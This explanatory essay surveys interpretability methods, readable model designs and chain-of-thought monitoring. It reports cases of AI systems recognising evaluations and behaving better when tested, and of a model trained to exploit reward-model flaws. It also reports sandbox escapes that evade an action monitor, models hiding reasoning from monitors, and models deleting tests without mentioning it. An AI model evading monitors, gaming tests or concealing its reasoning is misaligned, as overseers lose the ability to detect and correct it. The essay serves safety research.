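Prototype networks replace the named concepts with examples. *This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, describes the best-known version for images. The network's early layers convert each patch of a photograph into a list of numbers. The network compares these lists with stored prototypes, each corresponding to a patch from a training photograph, and keeps the best match for each prototype. The score for each bird species is a weighted sum of these match scores. A birdwatcher can see that the network chose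 a species because the bird's head and wing resembled those in particular training photographs.

Prototypes take less work than concepts because nobody has to label heads and wings. On photographs of 200 bird species, switching from an ordinary network to its prototype version reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. That loss is modest, although a developer who cares about rare species might not want to accept it.

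The explanation is also weaker than it looks. The network shows two patches and a similarity score, and the viewer has to guess what makes them similar, for example the shape of the beak, the colour of the feathers or the blurred leaves behind them. The layers that computed the similarity are as opaque as those in any other network. Madsen and colleagues describe a version for text, PRISM, which builds each prediction from a small number of prototypes tied to groups of similar training examples, and they say it is much smaller than their own model.

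### Setting most weights to zero

Concept bottlenecks and prototypes leave the early layers unreadable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole calculation readable. Their networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Layers of neurons update the lists, and parts called attention heads copy information from one token to another. The model predicts the next token from the final list.

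In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron is connected to every number in the list, so its role is spread over thousands of weights. Gao and colleagues removed most of these connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated calculations. Because the limit applied only to nonzero weights, the researchers could also make the network wider to give concepts more room.

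They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on the task, which is evidence that the network uses that circuit.

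The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, which is small enough to describe in full. One neuron is active after either kind of opening mark. Another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark comes next.

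Predicting something new is a better test of an explanation. Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If this explanation is correct, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers learned something about models they couldn't read by studying one they could.

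Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Part of this gap comes from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but scattered weights don't form solid blocks, and the chip's more flexible circuits perform only about 60 trillion. Better software could recover some of the lost speed, but the researchers think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also haven't managed to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

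Interpreting these networks also takes human labor. The team worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even after trimming, the bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network. A more systematic follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. Explaining individual weights is still far from understanding how all of them work together on a hard task.

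### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has focused on scale instead. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, applies the concept bottleneck to language. An automatic system labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with 33,732 concepts. People rated a sample of the concept names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people, though the raters agreed with one another only moderately.

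The concepts enter after the last layer of the transformer. There, a module splits the final list of numbers into three parts, so that the score of any candidate token is

score = named concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Suppose the token "goal" gets 3.0 from the concept "football," 1.5 from unlabelled concepts and 0.5 from the remainder, for a total of 5.0. A user can see that "football" contributed most and can reduce its contribution.

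This sum is exact, as Guide Labs stresses, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so any split would give an exact sum. If the module had missed football entirely, the remainder would be 3.5 and the total still 5.0. The useful tests are how small the remainder is and whether changing a concept changes the text.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6 percent of the size of the contributions, and 89.3 percent after the model was tuned to follow instructions. These figures include about 101,000 unlabelled concepts, so the named concepts' share is smaller, and they don't report it. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) shows that some of the unlabelled concepts are recognisable, such as British spelling, typing errors and broken characters. But researchers have to identify these concepts after training,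 much as they do in ordinary models with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

The team kept the remainder, although removing it would force everything through the concepts. When they tried removing it from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model scored about 31 percent instead of 36 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage from four options. Since guessing gives 25 percent, the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

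Changing the concepts by hand works only moderately well. At first, about a third of the less common concepts did not respond at any strength, and Guide Labs had to train the model to react to such changes. An AI judge then scored the presence of the chosen concept at 1.25 out of 2 and the quality of the text at 1.06. Asking for the concept in the prompt, on an earlier version of the model, had scored 0.91 and 1.59. So adjusting a concept gets more of it into the text than asking does, but the text is worse. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies the method to safety, suppressing the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for explosives, without retraining the model.

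The table gives average benchmark scores in percent for Steerling-8B and ordinary open models of similar size. Guide Labs produced the Steerling scores itself and took most of the others from reports by those models' developers.

| Model | Base version, 7 tests | Instruction-tuned, 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
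| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, December 2025) announced reaching that size "without sacrificing performance." The release note, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), made the more cautious claim that the model performs within range of others trained on two to seven times more data. The base version beats two older models but trails the other four in the comparison by 8 to 16 points. After instruction tuning, the model trails LLaMA3 by 22 points.

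But none of these models is a fair control. All of them used 2 to 16 times more computation than Steerling, and most generate text from left to right, while Steerling fills in blanks within a block of text. LLaDA, which also fills in blanks, is 10 points ahead. Guide Labs also made mistakes unrelated to concepts. It hid too much of the text from the model late in training, and it included too little mathematics and code. A shorter second run that corrected these mistakes raised Steerling's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 17 points.

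### Is readability affordable?

This evidence can be read as a sign that developers have neglected readable models. Steerling's main training run took 320 older Nvidia chips about three weeks, which is tiny by the standards of leading developers, and the result beat some ordinary models trained on more. Its concept module should also take up a smaller share of larger models. With a fixed list of concepts, the module makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model Guide Labs trained and 4 percent in Steerling, and it would fall below 1 percent in a frontier model. Madsen and colleagues conclude that readability adds a small, fixed overhead and that a readable frontier model is feasible. If they are right, the opacity of today's leading models is largely a choice about where to spend money.

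On the other reading, getting the most capable models means, for now, accepting opacity. No readable design has matched a frontier model, and Steerling still trails the better ordinary models of its size. The designs also differ in how much of the calculation they make readable, and the one that makes all of it readable is by far the most expensive.

The second reading seems clearly right for weight-sparse transformers. More money would produce larger ones, but a developer could use the same money to train a much more capable ordinary model. The first reading is closer to the truth for narrow image tasks such as grading X-rays, because the measured losses are small and a hospital doesn't need its X-ray model to do other tasks.

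It is still unclear whether concept-based language models must perform worse than ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module, and this comparison is their best evidence that the performance loss does not grow with scale. They describe it as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the amounts they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used roughly 250 times more computation than the largest of these models, and no matching model was trained without the module. The fitted curves also imply that, with unlimited computation, models with concepts would perform better than those without. The researchers suspect that the curves are too steep because the concept list overloaded the smallest models, so the curves can't establish much about frontier models.

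A decisive test would compare pairs of models trained on the same data with the same computation, one with the concept module and one without, at several sizes up to at least 8 billion parameters. It would measure how much more computation the readable model needs to predict text as well as the other. This is more informative than the difference in error, which can look deceptively small. In Guide Labs' fit for ordinary left-to-right models, error is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.06. By that fit, a model with 1 percent more error needs about 18 percent more computation to close the gap, and one with 5 percent more error needs more than twice as much. Readability would be practical if the extra computation stayed near 18 percent at every size, but if it doubled with each step up in size, a frontier developer would have a good reason not to build readable models.

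The pairs would also have to use an equally strict standard for what counts as readable. A model can keep its accuracy by relying more on the remainder or the unlabelled concepts, so each result should include the share that named concepts carry and a test of whether changing them changes the answer. The missing twin for Steerling would not be expensive. Guide Labs' main run took about 161,000 chip-hours, or about $320,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

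## Reading a network after it has been trained

Few language models in use today have a readable design. To find out what the others are doing, researchers have to start from the models' activations, which requires white-box access. This research is called interpretability, or mechanistic interpretability when the aim is to recover the calculation itself. The second condition for necessary opacity is that no tool can read the design the developer used. Whether that condition holds depends on how far interpretability has progressed.

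### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a text is in French. She runs French and non-French texts through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. The model's own weights stay fixed. For each new text, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, as the credit-scoring formula does with facts about a borrower, and a high score means the text is probably French.

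In the earlier example of five concepts sharing two neurons, the test for French was in effect a linear probe. It wrongly detected French in a text about both baseball and dates, and a real probe can fail in the same way.

Probes need so little compute that they can run on everything a model reads and writes. Their main drawback is that the researcher must decide in advance what to look for and find labelled examples of it. If she wants a probe to detect French but all her French texts are recipes, it may detect cooking instead. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

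To find out whether a model uses information found in its activations, researchers change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay from Google DeepMind, describes a case involving Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers altered its activations by subtracting a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Researchers can find such a direction by comparing the activations on a prompt that mentions a test with those on a matched prompt that doesn't.

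### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance. It is a small network that converts the activations at one layer into a long list of numbers called features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. If h is the original activations, ĥ the rebuilt ones and f₁ to fₘ the features, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

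The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, because a list with every feature active would be no easier to read than the original activations. A larger λ gives shorter lists and worse reconstructions.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Features come without names, so a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

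The loss favours short descriptions, which are not always the true ones. One example is the earlier text about baseball and dates, with activations of 0.19 and 0.59, and an autoencoder whose five features match the five concepts.

| Reading of the activations | Reconstruction error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball at 1 and dates at 1 (true) | 0 | 2.00 × λ |
| French at 0.62 (false) | 0 | 0.62 × λ |

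Both readings rebuild the activations exactly, and the false one has the lower loss. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so exact collisions like this should be much rarer.

The labels can also be wrong, and they remain guesses until somebody tests them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an open model that adds the word "John" when the prompt is about who wrote one of the Gospels or about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Labels for autoencoder features often come from the same kind of procedure and can fail in the same way.

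*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates how much is lost when a model's activations at a single layer are replaced with the reconstruction a leading autoencoder builds from its features. The model usually became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that this seemed true, though converting the damage into computation is hard to do well. The estimate is two years old, but it is a reason not to treat a list of labelled features as a full account of a layer.

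Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed. It reduced the reconstruction error, but nobody knew what a given error implied about their understanding of the model. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected a probe built from a few sparse features to perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Attempts to use the features to make a model forget specific knowledge also went badly. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

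### Circuit tracing

A list of features at one layer doesn't explain how the model got from the question to the answer. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and co-authors introduced in 2025, links features across layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* later applied it to a mechanism researchers already knew.

In the standard version, researchers first train a substitute for the model's blocks of neurons. The substitute receives the same input as a block and learns to imitate its output with only a few features active at a time. The researchers then run one prompt and choose one word of the answer. For each pair of connected features, a program calculates the earlier feature's contribution to the later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the strength of the connection. The program then deletes the weak connections, leaving a graph that leads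 from the words of the prompt to the chosen word.

Anthropic used such a graph to investigate odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active before the model called the tool, and it competed with a feature for the 92 in the tool's result.

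Suppose the first feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.8 to the answer, and the second has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 (all four numbers are invented). The first contributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the second 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, so the model answers 491. The real graph was evidence that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that answer more than on the tool's result.

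An attribution graph covers one word of one answer. It describes a substitute built to imitate the model rather than the model itself, and whatever the substitute fails to imitate appears in the graph as an unexplained remainder. The standard method also takes as given which earlier words the model attended to, so it can trace information from one word to another but can't explain why the model attended to those words.

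### Natural language autoencoders

The newest of the four methods replaces the list of features with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to read. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations for a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training minimises the average of

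‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the text and R(z) is the reconstruction.

The verbalizer has never received activations as input, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers begin by training both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text passages. Then they have the verbalizer describe many activations and reward it for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

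Quality is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The summaries alone usually score 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained versions score 0.6 to 0.8, so even the best descriptions miss about a fifth of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code, such as one that carried information in the order of the paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse.

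False statements are a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Descriptions were right about themes more often than about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. The researchers could measure this rate only for claims about the text the model had read, because they had no independent record of the model's internal reasoning. The verbalizer is itself a large, opaque language model, and it may infer things that the activations don't contain.

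One experiment provides some direct evidence that the descriptions capture information the model uses. Given a first line that ended "had to grab it," Opus 4.6 normally completed the couplet with "rabbit," and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese." They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit," and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the poems made little sense.

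The method is also slow. It writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so it becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. The main training stage for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. That costs about $1,150 at the rate of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. An outside group could afford this for a medium-sized model if it had the weights, but the largest models may be too expensive.

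### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its own checks of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but the word does not seem to have triggered the switch. The autoencoders' descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne."

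The early references to Russian led the team to suspect the training data. The team then found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This is probably the best evidence that the method is useful, because the team could confirm the cause without trusting the descriptions.

The audit also examined whether the model recognised tests without saying so, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. The researchers described 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. As a baseline, they applied the same method to 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work by their own staff. It flagged two (4 percent), both conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of the 16 sets of tests, and on 7 of those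 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually registered. The researchers instead made the prompts more realistic, which should lower the rate, and it fell or stayed the same on all 11 sets they tried. That supports using the measure for comparisons, but not reading 20 percent as the model's own estimate of the chance that it is in a test. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the measure gave a lower level of awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 randomly chosen tokens missed the relevant passage.

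Anthropic also ran an automated auditing benchmark in which the correct diagnosis was known. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly prefer this. An AI agent had to discover that the model had learned about the flaws and was exploiting them.

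Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably observed with earlier tools. The autoencoder also helped agents that had all the training data succeed more often. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. They revealed features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

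The benefit was narrower than these results may suggest. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found, and one trained on a later layer of the model didn't reveal the reward-model idea. The researchers had also added a clause to the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which was a reasonable correction but helps tools that read activations.

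### Two laboratories change their priorities

Many researchers originally hoped to understand networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team stopped making this its main goal. It planned to work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on test tasks with a clear result. The team thought near-complete reverse engineering was still far off, though it didn't rule out success with more time and money. Nanda had already become less ambitious when the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. He had come to think that identifying most of a model's concepts most of the time would be useful alongside other safety methods.

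One critic commented under the essay that scientific breakthroughs often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would be useful. This is a fair objection to abandoning basic research everywhere, but the team had not proposed that. The team also had good reason to want practical tests after its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, because it could not tell from better reconstruction scores whether it was making progress.

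A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift by Anthropic's team. The team had mainly focused on decomposing networks into parts and explaining fully how these produce behaviour. It now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey first argues that this work is urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and because investigators need to find out why some AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

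Both teams can inspect every weight of their own company's models, so secrecy did not hold them back. Their decisions to change course are therefore good evidence that a large part of the opacity of frontier models is technical. These decisions don't prove that full understanding is impossible, and Lindsey's reasons would apply even if reaching it were merely slow.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

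Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, helped produce the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in one neuron. Researchers usually attributed this to superposition, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to undo. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misjudged the problem and that most of this untangling is unnecessary.

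One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape common to both. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to network design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. If this is right, much of the original network's opacity was an accident of its design, and engineers removed it while trying to make networks learn better.

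Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he treats each as a separate "pole." He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are still not understood. He thinks many apparent mixtures are natural extensions of one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and eventually "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy."

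Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how far one looks into weak activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire, tested the idea more directly by switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another Qwen model. The model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. By the scaling curve that Guide Labs fitted to its ordinary models, making up for this would take about 60 percent more training computation. This loss is much smaller than the tenfold or greater loss Bushnaq estimated for sparse autoencoders, though the comparison is rough because the two tests differ in several ways.

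Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe each neuron they studied and then tested the descriptions, which addresses the problem of untested labels. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage and was right 95 percent of the time. But the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado is fairly easy to tell from a random one. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

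Research outside Goodfire supports part of the argument. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

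Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent probably measure different things, since one can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how a million of them combine to produce a decision. And if 3 percent of a million neurons remain unexplained, something important could go unnoticed in any of those 30,000.

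The detailed measurements come from open models, so it is also uncertain how far the results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a generally sympathetic response, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret. Those companies could find out by running the same tests.

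### Necessary with which tools?

A model's weights don't change after its release unless the developer changes them, but researchers may become able to answer more questions by studying them. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His estimate of 90 percent concerns a different model and uses a different measure, so the increase doesn't measure progress precisely, but he credits better tools as well as more modern models. The tools are still changing quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to a recent method for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers.

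Better tools may not reveal everything. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that certain models can contain planted flaws that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model. This limits the search for deliberately hidden flaws, but it doesn't imply that a model's ordinary workings are unreadable.

A company that calls its model's opacity necessary is claiming that current tools cannot answer a particular question about the model. In early 2026, Anthropic could find out why Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, but no laboratory could fully explain how such a model produces its answers. The claim is more credible if the company has tried current tools or let outsiders try them. If it keeps the old weights and the inputs to important decisions, investigators may later be able to explain decisions that nobody can explain today.

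## Written reasoning as a record of how a model decides

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone who receives this text can see the model's plan and the facts it used without any special tool. Probes and autoencoders, by contrast, need the model's activations, which developers rarely share.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes written reasoning as a new opportunity to catch models that intend to misbehave. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several other organisations wrote the paper. They warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed and that the opportunity might be fragile, so they asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect what a model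 is doing from its outputs and written reasoning. The monitor is typically another AI model (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Why models need to write

A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones but not the reverse, so the model can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next token. To take more, it has to write out intermediate results and use that text as input.

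Suppose a model can do four steps in one pass through its layers, and a problem takes 12 steps, each depending on the one before. The model needs three passes, so it has to put the results of steps 4 and 8 in its text, where a person may be able to check them. A later model that can do all 12 steps in one pass doesn't need to write anything before answering. It may still write out its reasoning, but the text doesn't have to match the calculation.

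A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer, even when the model needs to write that reasoning to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from what influenced its answer. A bank's model might need to write down its arithmetic to work out whether an applicant can afford a loan. If the applicant's foreign name led the model to assume a lower future income, the text could show all the arithmetic without mentioning the name.

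A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. Monitorability is a weaker requirement, because the monitor only has to predict something specific about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, measures monitorability by multiplying the share of bad runs the monitor flags by the share of good runs it clears. A monitor that flags 80 percent of bad runs and clears 90 percent of good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

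### Planting a hint

Nobody has an independent record of a model's real reasons to compare with its written reasoning, so researchers supply a reason themselves. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint such as "the user thinks the answer is A," and look at the cases where the hint changed the answer. If the written reasoning in those cases doesn't mention the hint, it has left out something that affected the answer.

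Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use hints that give the correct answer. If p₀ is the share of correct answers without the hint and p₁ the share with it, then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct hinted answers should be due to the hint. The score is the share of those answers in which the monitor finds that the reasoning relies on the hint, divided by R and capped at 1.

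Suppose a model is right in one of four runs without the hint and in all four with it. Then R = (1 − 0.25)/1 = 0.75. If the monitor finds reliance on the hint in two of the four hinted runs, the score is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. If it finds reliance in three, the score is 1. Wang and colleagues used four runs per test item, so only averages over many items mean much. The score is also lenient, because R is a minimum and the model may have used the hint in all four runs.

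Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small open model from ByteDance, scored 77.9 percent on logic questions, 54.4 on engineering and 40.8 on science, even when the prompt told it not to reveal a hint. OpenAI's tests also include questions with planted answers, according to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026). On OpenAI's standard tests, the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less revealing than that of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

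Hint tests cover only the influences that researchers thought to plant, but a loan applicant would care more about the others.

### What changed in 2026

In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* and expected oversight of AI to erode unless someone intervened. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

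One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The previous maximum was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of problem difficulty, and they reflect what a model can do without writing, which may be more than it usually does.

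Another is models' limited control over what they write while reasoning. Researchers measure this by telling a model how to write its reasoning, for example to work through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome." In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7 percent of the time in its reasoning and 61.9 percent of the time in its final answers. OpenAI, which took part in that study, called the low scores good news. The trade news site Forkast gives much higher figures for OpenAI's later models, 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for its successor Astra.

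AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out content when told to, but had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. It had no figures on how often models leave out content in ordinary use. Controllability is also an imperfect guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relation between the two across 12 models depended on the instruction and the monitoring test.

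AISI's main result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 comes from a test in which researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A monitor with access only to the models' actions tried to detect the escapes. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs. When it did make an attempt, it escaped without an alert 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. About 16 percent of all its runs therefore ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The result suggests that developers who lose the reasoning text can't count on action records to replace it, though it doesn't show that the model's reasoning became less revealing.

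Written reasoning still reveals a good deal. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, but the model wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and could evade the company's monitors when instructed to. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

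It also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitors relied on the reasoning text, the number of flags would have fallen somewhat even if behaviour had not improved. Anthropic's safety argument has a similar weakness. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company took some reassurance from the lack of warning signs in earlier models, which it believed could not reliably hide bad goals. A lack of warning signs becomes weaker evidence as models get better at controlling what they write.

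### Training that shapes the text

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a coding model writes in its reasoning that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and the developer penalises such plans. The model can avoid the penalty by fixing the bug or by deleting the test without mentioning it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* recounts OpenAI's 2025 finding that penalising a model when a monitor flags its reasoning can lead it to keep misbehaving without writing about it.

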